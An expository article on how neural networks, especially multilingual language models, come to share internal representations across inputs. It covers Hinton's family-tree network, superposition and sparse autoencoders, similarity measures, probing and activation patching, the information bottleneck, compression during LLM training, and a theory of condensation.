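# How neural networks form shared internal representations from varied inputs

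## What is a shared representation, and how is one detected?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which its developers set by training the program on examples instead of writing rules by hand. A trained network processes each input in stages, and the long list of numbers it computes at a given stage is its representation of the input there. A shared representation is internal structure that the network uses for different inputs because of what they have in common.

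Translation is the usual example. An English sentence and its Polish translation may not share a single word, yet they produce related lists of numbers inside a multilingual language model. These lists are most alike around the middle of the computation and less alike near the input and output. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collect the evidence for this pattern in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. The pattern matters in practice because a model fine-tuned for a task in one language can often do the same task in others. It is also disputed, because networks keep a good deal of language-specific material too, and "similar" has several meanings that call for different tests.

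### Units, layers and training

*Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) describes a neural network as many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit has an activity level, which is a single number. To compute it, the network multiplies the activity of each incoming unit by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve, such as one that maps any value into the range from 0 to 1. Units are usually arranged in layers, each feeding the next, from input to output. The units between the input and output layers are called hidden units, and nobody specifies what they should represent.

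The activity levels of a layer's units, listed in order, form a vector, which can be treated as a point in space. Two units give a point on a plane, and four thousand units give a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. Researchers therefore describe representations geometrically. The points for two inputs can be close together or far apart, and a property of the input can correspond to a direction in the space.

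Training starts from small random weights. The network processes an example, a program compares the output with the desired one, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After many repetitions, the outputs are mostly right and the hidden units have acquired a pattern of responses.

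A language model is a network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Its first and longest phase of training needs no human labels, because the next token is already in the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the vectors, moves some information between token positions, and adds its result to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the total, traces of the original words can remain after many layers, alongside much more abstract information.

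So a sentence has no single representation in such a model. An investigator has to pick a layer, then either pick some token positions or average over all of them, and the choice affects the result. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to identify the most semantically informative deep representations*, found that averaging over tokens inflated the similarity between translated sentences at every layer, and most in the first and last layers, where a model handles features specific to one language.

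### An English family and an Italian one

Modern language models are too large to inspect by eye, but shared representations are easy to see in a much smaller network. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart in the same position. Twelve relationship words, such as "father" and "niece", yield 104 facts of the form person, relationship, person. Hinton trained a network on 100 of these facts and kept the other 4 as a test.

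The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. To ask who Colin's aunts are, one switches on the units for Colin and "has-aunt", and the output units for both aunts should turn on. Because each person had a separate unit, the input contained no information about which people were similar. But the network had to pass the person's input through a layer of only six units before combining it with the relationship, and six units were too few for each person to have their own.

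After 1,500 passes through the training facts, Hinton looked at the weights into those six units. One unit mainly separated English from Italian. Most of the others ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar patterns. A second unit encoded generation, with an intermediate activity level for the middle generation, and another encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to. The input does not include generation or branch. The network learned to encode these latent variables, or unobserved causes of the data, because they make the facts easier to predict.

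The network got all four held-out facts right in one run and three of four in another run that started from different random weights. Eight answers are weak evidence, and the network does much worse when training omits many more facts. The test was still fair, because the person in each test question had appeared in training with other people but never with the correct answer. A method that relied on direct correlations between input and output would therefore have been biased against the correct answer. In every test case, the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family, an error that is a sign of shared representation.

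### Merging, factoring and superposition

People often describe what Hinton's network did as compression, which can mean either merging or factoring. Merging gives different inputs the same internal state, so no later layer can recover the difference between them. Factoring stores what several inputs have in common once and their differences separately, so it can preserve all the information.

The two families are an example of factoring. Units that serve both families encode a person's position in the tree, a separate unit encodes nationality, and the later layers can use both to name the correct person. None of the six units encoded a person's sex, and Hinton's explanation is that every relationship word already determines the sex of the answer. The same network could therefore also have merged the representations of some people. For example, Colin and his sister Charlotte have the same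 father, mother, uncles and aunts, and the facts include "has-sister" only for Colin and "has-brother" only for Charlotte. A network could give the two siblings the same state in the six-unit layer and still answer every question about them.

For text, what varies between inputs with a common content is the surface form: the particular words, language, syntax or medium. A network that merged an English sentence with its French translation could not continue each in its own language, whereas a network that factored them could. ("Semantic compression" is also a name for shortening the prompts that people send to language models, which is a separate subject.)

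A third phenomenon, superposition, resembles the other two but is distinct from both. It concerns features, which are directions in a network's activity that each represent one property of the input. The further a point lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. In some networks that turn words into vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. If all features had to be at right angles, a layer with a thousand units could hold at most a thousand. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can exceed this limit. They trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped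 the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, no longer all at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of noise.

Language models have reason to do the same. As *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out, they must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. High-dimensional spaces have a lot of room for this because most random pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. Even in 100 dimensions, most pairs are within about six degrees of a right angle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) overstates the room available by repeating an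 estimate that 100 dimensions can hold 100,000 directions, all between 88 and 92 degrees apart. A mathematical limit called the Welch bound rules this out, since at least one pair in a set that large must be more than five degrees off a right angle.

In superposition, features share dimensions but remain mostly recoverable, unlike in merging, and they need not have anything in common, unlike in factoring. Packing features together this way works best when they rarely occur together. But overlap can also be meaningful, which makes shared structure harder to detect. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the directions of related features overlap because the overlap encodes their relation, and supports this with human ratings for a fairly small set of features. Two directions may therefore overlap because their features have common content or only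 because they were packed into the same dimensions, and the angle between them is not enough to tell which.

Superposition also makes single units hard to read. In a small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined, one unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first. It rewrites each activity vector x as a short weighted sum:

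x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that feature for the given input. Training penalises reconstruction error and also the total strength of the features, which keeps all but a few features inactive at once. From a layer of 512 units, Bricken and colleagues extracted dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features and studied one of 4,096 closely. Anthropic, where they worked, later applied the approach to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024).

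If one such feature becomes active for the same idea in English and in French, that suggests the representation is shared. But the analyst chooses the size of the dictionary, and a feature that covers both languages in a small dictionary can split into narrower ones in a large one. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether features are real components of a model or a convenient description of it. Hinton had made the related point in 1989 that whether a concept sits in one unit or spreads over many depends on the vocabulary used to describe the concepts.

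### Geometric similarity

Evidence that two sets of inputs have a shared representation comes in three grades. The weakest and most common is geometric similarity, which means that two sets of representations have the same pattern of near and far neighbours, even if their axes differ. To measure it, researchers feed in matched inputs, such as a thousand English sentences and their translations, and check whether English sentences whose vectors are close together have translations whose vectors are also close together. The two sets of vectors can come from different networks and have different numbers of dimensions.

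Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed the measure that became standard, centered kernel alignment (CKA). Put one set of vectors in a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and the other set in a table Y with its rows in the same order. Subtract from every column its own average. In its simplest form the score is then

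CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Another way to see it is to make, for each set, a grid of how similar every input is to every other, and then measure how well the two grids agree. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the centred grids. It runs from 0 to 1.

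CKA stays the same if one rotates either set of points or enlarges it evenly in all directions. Kornblith and colleagues argued that a measure should ignore only these changes, since the numbering of units is arbitrary but relative distances are informative, because networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on which inputs lie far apart. They proved that a measure that also ignores uneven stretching, on the grounds that a following layer could undo that too, fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. It then gives the same score to every pair of full-rank representations, however different they are.

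CKA can give two networks a high similarity score when they match in the few directions along which activity varies most but differ in the rest. This happens because it compares all distances at once, and those distances depend mostly on these few directions. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that CKA is also sensitive to the ratio of units to inputs, a bias that can make networks look similar when they are not.

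Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each input, it finds the k closest other inputs in each of the two representations and counts how many appear on both lists, then averages this overlap across all inputs. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses, the measure considers which inputs are neighbours but ignores how far away they are. Two representations can agree on every small cluster but arrange the clusters quite differently. The score also depends on the number of inputs in the sample, because a denser sample changes which inputs count as close neighbours.

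Information Imbalance, which Acevedo and colleagues used on translated sentences, differs from both in having a direction. For each input, find its nearest neighbour in representation A. Then rank all other inputs by distance in representation B, starting from 0 for the closest, and look up the rank of that same neighbour. With N inputs,

Δ(A→B) = 2/(N − 1) × the average of those ranks

An imbalance of 0 from A to B means that A predicts the neighbours in B perfectly, and a value near 1 means that A doesn't help predict them. Suppose A records a person's generation and branch, as Hinton's network did, and B records only the generation. Close neighbours in A are then also close in B, but people who are close in B may come from different branches and so lie far apart in A. The imbalance is therefore smaller from A to B than from B to A, which shows that A holds more information.

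Acevedo and colleagues made two checks that help interpret such scores. When they shuffled the sentence pairs so that translations no longer matched, the imbalance rose to 1 at every layer, as expected. They also calculated that, for simple random (Gaussian) data, two representations with only about 20 per cent of their features in common would have an imbalance of 0.2. So a score can look close to perfect even when many features are not shared.

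Two sentences can also have similar representations merely because they share punctuation, names, numbers or borrowed words. Acevedo and colleagues left out the last two tokens of each sentence because nearly all were punctuation and would have made any two sentences look alike. Chance agreement also raises raw similarity scores, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues for calibrated ones.

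### Coordinate alignment

Even a perfect geometric score leaves open whether the rest of the network can treat the two sets of inputs alike. Three words and two dimensions are enough to see why. Suppose a network places the French words exactly where the English ones are, but turned by 90 degrees:

| Word | English | French | English first coordinate | French first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
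| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| kitten | (0.9, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| truck | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 |

In both languages, cat and kitten are 0.14 apart, kitten and truck 1.27, and cat and truck 1.41. CKA is therefore 1, each word has the same nearest neighbour in both languages, and the Information Imbalance is 0 in both directions.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activity. If we train one on the English words, it can classify all three correctly with the rule "a first coordinate above 0.5 means animal." The same rule labels all three French words "not an animal," which is right for the truck but wrong for both animals.

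The probe fails here partly because its threshold is too high for the French points. The French animals still score above the French truck on the first coordinate, so a lower threshold would fix the probe. The same problem occurs in real comparisons, where one language may be shifted as a whole relative to another. Subtracting each language's average before the test removes the shift. But rotating the French points by a further 90 degrees, to (−1, 0), (−0.9, −0.1) and (0, −1), gives the animals the lowest scores on the first coordinate, so adjusting the threshold no longer helps. The geometric scores are still perfect.

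Both French versions lack coordinate alignment. Two sets of representations have this property when they encode the same content along the same directions, so a probe trained on one set works on the other without refitting. Doshi and colleagues applied the probe test just described to small transformers they had trained on artificial languages with a common hidden structure. The networks showed geometric similarity even without alignment. Alignment depended on how much training text mixed the two languages.

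A failed test has to be read with care, since there may be a simple conversion between the two sets. In the 90-degree example, the rule that turns (x, y) into (y, −x) puts every French word exactly on its English counterpart, after which the English probe works. Researchers call a learned conversion of this kind stitching. They use it to connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and see whether the hybrid still performs. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, conclude that similarity is always relative to the readouts and conversions that one allows. They define the usable information in a representation Z about a property Y as

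I(Z→Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H(Y) is the lowest prediction error that a permitted set of predictors can reach without seeing Z, and H(Y | Z) the lowest error they can reach with it. Allow only the unrotated English probe, and the French points carry no usable information about animals. Allow rotations, and they carry as much as the English ones.

Stitching also depends on direction. A layer converts its input to its output, so a forward stitch always exists. But if the layer maps different inputs to the same output, no stitch can recover the input from the output. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require a good stitch in both directions before calling two representations functionally similar.

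Probes can also help to tell merging from factoring, which a similarity score cannot do on its own. Suppose the English words have a third coordinate of 0, and the French words have the same first two coordinates as their translations but a third coordinate of 1, so that "cat" is (1, 0, 0) in English and (1, 0, 1) in French. In this factored representation, the animal probe carries over from one language to the other, and a second probe can read the language from the third coordinate. If the network had merged the two words by putting both at (1, 0), the animal probe would still carry over, but no probe could recover the language. In the factored version, the English "cat" is closer to the English "kitten" than to the French "cat", so translations can share content without being close neighbours.

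A successful cross-language probe shows that one property can be read in the same way in both languages. The network may still encode other properties separately, and the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property, such as sentence length. The probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the direction the probe found, because a layer can contain information that a probe detects but no later computation uses.

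### Causal reuse

Finding out what a network uses requires intervening in its computation. Causal reuse means that an internal state taken from one context produces the matching behaviour when inserted in another, and the main way to test for it is activation patching. Suppose a model completes the English text "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the French text "La capitale de l'Angleterre est" with "Londres". The investigator runs the French text and saves the vector at "Angleterre" in a middle layer. She then runs the English text, replaces the vector at "France" in the same layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run.

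If the model now answers "London", the later layers have used the country from the French text but still given the answer in English, as one would expect from a factored representation. "Londres" would mean that the patch transferred the language along with the content. If the answer stays "Paris", the French state may be of no use in an English context, or the model may have copied the information about the country to a later token before the layer where she intervened. The second explanation is plausible because Acevedo and colleagues found the common content of translated sentences spread over many tokens. Investigators therefore repeat the patch at many layers and positions. They also insert states from unrelated texts to check that the change depends on the content.

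Patching supports stronger conclusions than probing because it tests whether the network's own later layers can use the representation. In the example of the turned points, an English computation that depends on a high first coordinate would fail on a patched French "cat", even if the two languages' geometries matched perfectly. A successful patch shows that later layers can use the foreign state, but only for the layers, positions and inputs tested. The two languages may still have reached that state through different steps, since separate early computations can feed a common later one. A whole activity vector also carries many things at once, so a patch may work because of something other than the property the investigator has in mind.

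Steering is more selective than replacing the whole vector, because the investigator strengthens or weakens one feature while the network runs and watches the output. If a direction found in English text makes a model write more formally in French, that is evidence that the model uses one feature for both languages. The direction might come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues included predictable effects on later computation among their criteria for a good feature. Overlap between features limits the method's precision. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out that if related features overlap for good reason, changing one will also change the others, and that forcing them to right angles to prevent this may distort the concepts themselves. Making the French text more formal might then also make it more polite, and the investigator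 would have to work out whether politeness was a side effect or part of what the direction represented in English.

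## What information does prediction let a network discard?

Training adjusts a language model's weights mostly just to improve its predictions. If two contexts always lead to the same continuations, the model can represent them the same way without losing accuracy. Merging contexts with different continuations reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on how much the continuations differ. Information theory makes this precise by measuring how much information a representation retains about the input and how much of that information helps predict the output.

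### The information bottleneck

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options involves 1 bit of uncertainty, and choosing between four involves 2. The mutual information between an input X and its representation Z is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z) = Σ p(x,z) log₂ [ p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z)) ]

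H(X) is the uncertainty about the input before one sees Z, H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. Unlike Almudévar and Ortega's usable information, mutual information does not limit how one decodes Z, so it includes information that no simple probe could extract.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked which of these bits are worth keeping. A recording of speech contains far more information than a transcript. Someone who wants only the words can throw nearly all of the extra away, while someone trying to identify the speaker needs it. Relevance therefore depends on a second variable, Y, which is whatever one has to predict. Tishby and colleagues looked for the representation that minimises

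I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term penalizes bits kept about the input, and the second rewards bits about the output. β sets how many input bits are worth keeping to gain one output bit. At β = 0, the best representation gives every input the same state. As β grows, finer distinctions between inputs become worthwhile.

Suppose a model sees one of four equally likely contexts, which mention either a cat or a dog in either English or French, and has to predict only the sound the animal makes. Telling all four contexts apart takes 2 bits, but the sound depends on just 1. With β = 2, the possible representations score as follows, and lower is better:

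| Representation | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One state per animal | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| One state per language | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A single state for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Merging by animal keeps the same useful bit as four separate states but stores half as much information, so it scores better whatever the value of β. It scores better than the single state only if β is above 1, because below that the penalty for storing the useful bit is larger than its benefit.

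If the model must instead predict the next word in the right language ("meows", "barks", "miaule" or "aboie"), it needs both bits, the animal and the language. Keeping four separate states scores −2, which is better than the −1 from merging by animal or by language. The network can no longer merge states without losing information it needs, but it can still share representations across inputs by encoding animal and language as separate factors.

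However, the objective gives the network no reason to factor its code. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) point out in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that mutual information stays the same under any reversible relabelling, so a factored code and four arbitrary, unrelated codes both score −2. The bottleneck can explain why a network would merge contexts, but something else must explain any preference for factoring.

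### Contexts with the same future

For a language model, the input is all the text so far and the prediction target is all the text to come. Computational mechanics, a theory that began with the study of prediction in chaotic systems, gives an exact rule for when two such inputs, or histories, can share a state. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories in the same causal state if and only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. "Causal" has a weak meaning here, since the definition involves only probabilities and not the interventions used to test for causal reuse.

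To find the causal states, one first groups histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then splits each group by the probabilities for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. The causal states are the groups that remain in the limit. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that knowing the causal state allows predictions as good as knowing the full history, that no set of states that predicts equally well stores less information, and that the causal states are the only set with both properties.

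A year later, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) connected this to the bottleneck in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*. They considered the simple case in which the output depends only on the current input. In that case, the bottleneck should give the causal states as β goes to infinity. In the first version of the animal example, the causal states are "cat" and "dog", since the language doesn't affect the sound. At finite β, the bottleneck can also give up some predictive information to save storage, at a rate of 1/β bits for each bit saved. Shalizi and Crutchfield considered any particular value of β arbitrary.

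In real text, the probabilities of what follows are probably almost never exactly the same for two contexts. A writer who has used "sofa" is more likely to use it again than one who wrote "couch", so even a choice between synonyms changes these probabilities slightly. If so, the exact rule permits very little merging, and most of the merging a language model does must slightly reduce its predictive accuracy.

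### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a trained transformer keeps the distinctions the theory requires. They generated training data with hidden Markov models, simple machines that move between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. As an illustration, they use one that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats.

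An observer who starts reading partway through does not know which step the machine has reached. The best she can do is hold a belief, which is a list η of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After she sees a token x, Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

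This small machine produces some differences that a predictor can discard and others that it must keep. An observer who has seen either 001 or 101 knows that the random bit comes next. The two histories have identical futures, so she can forget their first token. After either 01 or 10, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but she must still keep these histories separate because their later futures differ. If the next token is 0, the machine is certain to emit another 0 after 010 and a 1 after 100. An observer who had merged 01 with 10 because their next-token probabilities match would have to guess.

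A network that carries a single state forward has to preserve such distinctions if it is to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so Shai and colleagues thought it much less obvious that it would preserve them too. They first trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief about the hidden state is then a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal. They used linear regression to look for a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream that matched the beliefs, and found the fractal there. It appeared gradually over training. It was still clear when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and checked it on the other 80 per cent, but it collapsed to a point when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

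The second process Shai and colleagues studied emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The comparison somewhat favours the beliefs, since the regression was fitted to them, but the gap is large. The network had kept differences between beliefs that do not affect the next-token probabilities.

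For this second process, Shai and colleagues could recover the full pattern only by combining all the layers, and the last layer represented it poorly. This fits the theory, because the last layer only has to predict the next token and can merge states that lead to the same prediction. An investigator who looks at only one layer may therefore conclude that a network has merged two contexts when it still distinguishes them elsewhere.

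These networks were tiny, and the processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. The regression is a kind of probe, so it shows that the beliefs are present but not that the network uses them to update its predictions. For natural language, a full list of beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A large model would therefore have to compress them, for example by factoring them into separate parts.

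### Does training compress representations?

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* that the information bottleneck describes the goal of deep learning in general. Later layers cannot recover information that an earlier layer has lost, so each layer should ideally keep what is relevant to the output and discard the rest.

They also argued that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs outside the training data. They reasoned that with n training examples and a representation with K distinct states, the error in estimating how well the states predict the output can grow in proportion to K/√n. With fewer states, each one covers more examples, so what the network learns about it is more reliable.

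Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea on small networks with up to seven layers, the widest of which had 12 units. The task was to sort all 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. To estimate mutual information, they divided each unit's range of activity, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as the same. They repeated the training from 50 random starts.

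Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. In the first, short phase, the layers gained information about the class. In the second, which took up most of the training, they slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that once the error is small, the adjustments to the weights are mostly random noise. The weights then drift among settings that keep the error low, which erases details of the input that do not matter. They believed this was largely why deep networks do not overfit, that is, memorise their training examples and do worse on new ones.

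Other researchers soon questioned whether the second phase was real. The units in these networks had an output curve that flattens near −1 and 1. If the weights grow during training, more activity falls into the outermost bins, and the measured information drops because of the curve's shape. *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* (2018) reports no clear compression phase in networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and have no upper limit.

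Researchers have also challenged the claim that networks must compress to generalise. According to *The learning phases in NN* (2022), Saxe and colleagues found that networks can generalise without compressing, and that any compression happens alongside fitting. Goldfeld and colleagues also concluded that generalisation does not necessarily require compression.

More fundamentally, the measurement can show compression when the network has discarded no information. A trained network of this kind is deterministic, so it always gives the same input the same vector. If the 4,096 inputs produce 4,096 different vectors, each vector identifies its input exactly, however close together the vectors are. The true mutual information is then 12 bits both before and after the supposed compression, and only the number of inputs that fall into the same bins changes. Such clustering may still matter, since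 later layers may treat nearby points alike, but it is a geometric change and depends on the size of the bins. *The learning phases in NN* cites a 2021 review in which Geiger found the absence of compression more likely, and could not determine whether the geometric changes came from clustering or from a change of scale.

### Conklin and colleagues on large language models

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) revived the two-phase account for language models. It describes the 2017 experiments as a test on images of handwritten digits, but the networks that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby set out to study used the artificial patterns above. So the earlier evidence is even further removed from language models than the paper suggests.

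Sorting every unit's activity into bins would take too much memory in a large model. Conklin and colleagues instead used a soft-entropy estimator, which Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, had introduced. It first scales every vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and picks 100 random reference directions. Each vector then divides a total weight of 1 among the reference directions, with larger shares for those it points towards. Averaging the shares over all vectors gives a distribution, and the entropy of this distribution, H(Z), measures how widely the representations spread out. The calculation is then repeated for each label x separately, for example for all occurrences of the token "dog", which gives

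I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ p(x) H(Z | X = x)

The mutual information is high if the vectors for "dog" cluster in one small region and those for other tokens cluster elsewhere, and close to zero if the vectors for every token spread over the whole space. Conklin and colleagues averaged the entropies over all layers and rescaled them so that the largest possible value is 1.

They applied the method to OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. They compared versions with 1 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights (1B, 7B and 32B), using 10,000 samples of web text. For most results, X was the current token and Y the next one, but they also tried labels of two, three and four tokens on each side.

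The 7B model showed expansion followed by compression. Information about the next token rose early in training. Later, as the prediction error began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next one held steady. With labels of three or four tokens, both quantities fell in the later phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happens because a language model's input and output are both ordinary text, so over longer spans it is hard to compress one without the other. The 7B model's pattern also held with only 50 reference directions and with two other datasets in place of the web text.

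The 32B model followed a similar path, but the 1B model did not. It expanded normally, then fluctuated for much of training and moved slowly away from the theoretical bound. Conklin and colleagues conclude that small models have difficulty compressing, but their results for Pythia, an older family of open models, complicate this. The 1.4B Pythia model went through both phases, while the 6.9B one was still expanding late in training. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the 1B OLMo2 model. The number of weights alone therefore does not determine whether a model compresses. A small model may be able to compress a modest amount of data, and a larger one may need more data before it starts.

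### How close to optimal?

Conklin and colleagues describe the larger models as approaching optimal compression. They measure this with the ratio I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z), the number of bits a representation holds about the output for each bit it holds about the input. A model with a ratio of 1 is on their bound. In the first animal example, a representation with one state per animal has a ratio of 1, and a representation with four separate states has a ratio of 0.5.

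That bound works when the input fully determines the output, but text is less predictable. For example, two equally likely contexts might each be followed by their own usual word nine times out of ten and by the other's usual word otherwise. A representation that tells the contexts apart keeps 1 bit about the input but only 0.53 bits about the next word. That ratio of 0.53 is low even though no representation predicts better, and none predicts equally well while keeping less information about the input. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is generally looser than the true frontier, which they could not compute for the largest vocabularies, so distance from the bound does not measure how far a representation is from the best achievable one.

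The short labels cause a different problem because a language model's input is the whole preceding context, here up to 512 tokens, while the main results measure only the representation's information about the current token. A falling I(X;Z) may therefore mean that the model has replaced information about that token with information about the rest of the context. In the larger OLMo2 models, a greater share of the information was about context than in the 1B model.

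Shortening the context also means the bound may no longer hold. If X is the full context, Z can't contain more information about Y than about X, since everything in Z comes from X. If X is only the current token, Z can contain information about the next token that came from earlier words, so the ratio could in principle exceed 1. Some estimates with four-token labels do exceed the bound, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to noise from sparse data.

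The absolute numbers are estimates relative to the particular sample of text, not measurements of the true entropy of a model's representations, but they are useful for comparing models on the same data. These comparisons do not show that the models are optimal, but they support the narrower claim that, late in training, the larger OLMo2 models carry fewer bits about the current token for each bit about the next.

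Across 47 open models from six families, Conklin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between that ratio and average scores on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Taken alone, information about the current token had a correlation of −0.38 with performance, and information about the next token had almost none (0.08). The ratio accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation in the models' rankings, so most of the differences between models have other sources. It also had almost no correlation with scores on the instruction-following benchmark (0.07).

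A different measurement predicted average performance better. Conklin and colleagues estimated how much information a model's representations contain about which of two answers human raters preferred. This estimate correlated at 0.76 with the benchmark scores. Good models thus seem to differ from weaker ones in what information they keep as well as in how much they discard.

These correlations don't show that compression improves a model. Models in the same family share training data and methods, so the 47 models are not independent cases, and better data or longer training could raise both the ratio and the scores. Conklin and colleagues controlled for the number of weights in a separate analysis, but not for these other differences. They suggest that future work use the ratio to decide when to stop training or which saved copy of a model to keep, which would test its value more directly.

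## What does a network gain by storing common structure once?

There is a reason for a network to factor its representations once we account for the resources needed to store many inputs or look up parts of them. The information bottleneck alone does not provide one.

### Description length

The description length of some data is the number of bits needed to write the data down so that they can be reconstructed exactly. Suppose a three-word text is equally likely to be about music or cooking. Each word of a music text is "violin" or "drum" at random, and each word of a cooking text is "pan" or "spoon" at random. Encoding each word separately takes 2 bits per word, because there are four possible words, so the text takes 6 bits. But one of the 2 bits for each word gives the topic, which is the same for all three words. Storing the topic once takes 1 bit, and choosing between the topic's two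 words takes 1 bit per word, for a total of 4 bits. No code can do better on average, because there are 16 equally likely texts.

If n inputs have k bits in common, storing those bits once saves (n − 1) × k bits. The reader also needs the decoding rule, in this case which words belong to which topic, so a fair count includes the rule's length. If it didn't, one could compress Wikipedia to an empty file by hiding the whole text in the decompression program, an example Abram Demski (2025) gives in *Condensation*. But the rule is stored only once, so a rule that is longer than the bits it saves on one text can still reduce the total length over thousands of texts.

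A short code need not be a factored one. One could number the 16 texts and store only the number, which also takes 4 bits. The difference appears when someone wants only some of the words:

| Method of storage | Bits to read for all three words | For two words | For one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| One number for the whole text | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic once, plus one bit per word | 4 | 3 | 2 |

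Two words contain 3 bits of information, one for their shared topic and one for each word. If the words are stored separately, a reader who looks up both reads the topic twice. If the whole text is stored as a single number, the reader needs the entire number to answer any question. Only the factored code, which stores the topic once, uses the fewest possible bits in every column.

### Condensation

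Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) develops a theory of how to store information so that answering questions requires retrieving little of it. Demski explains it with an information desk. Visitors bring questions, and the answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of a visitor's questions, and the aim is to keep the amount of text she fetches small. In the example, the three questions ask for the first, second and third words. The topic goes in a notebook with all three tags, and the remaining bits go in three notebooks with one tag each. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski (2026) calls the resulting property local relevance, because a typical question needs only a small part of the stored information.

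In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables. Let Y_B be the latent variable tagged with the set of questions B. The cost of a set of questions A is

score(A) = Σ H(Y_B | all Y_C whose tags include B and more)

where the sum runs over every B that has at least one question in common with A. Each latent variable counts only for what it adds to the ones above it, because the clerk will have fetched those as well. The score cannot be lower than the joint uncertainty of the answers. A set of latent variables that reaches this minimum for every possible A is a perfect condensation.

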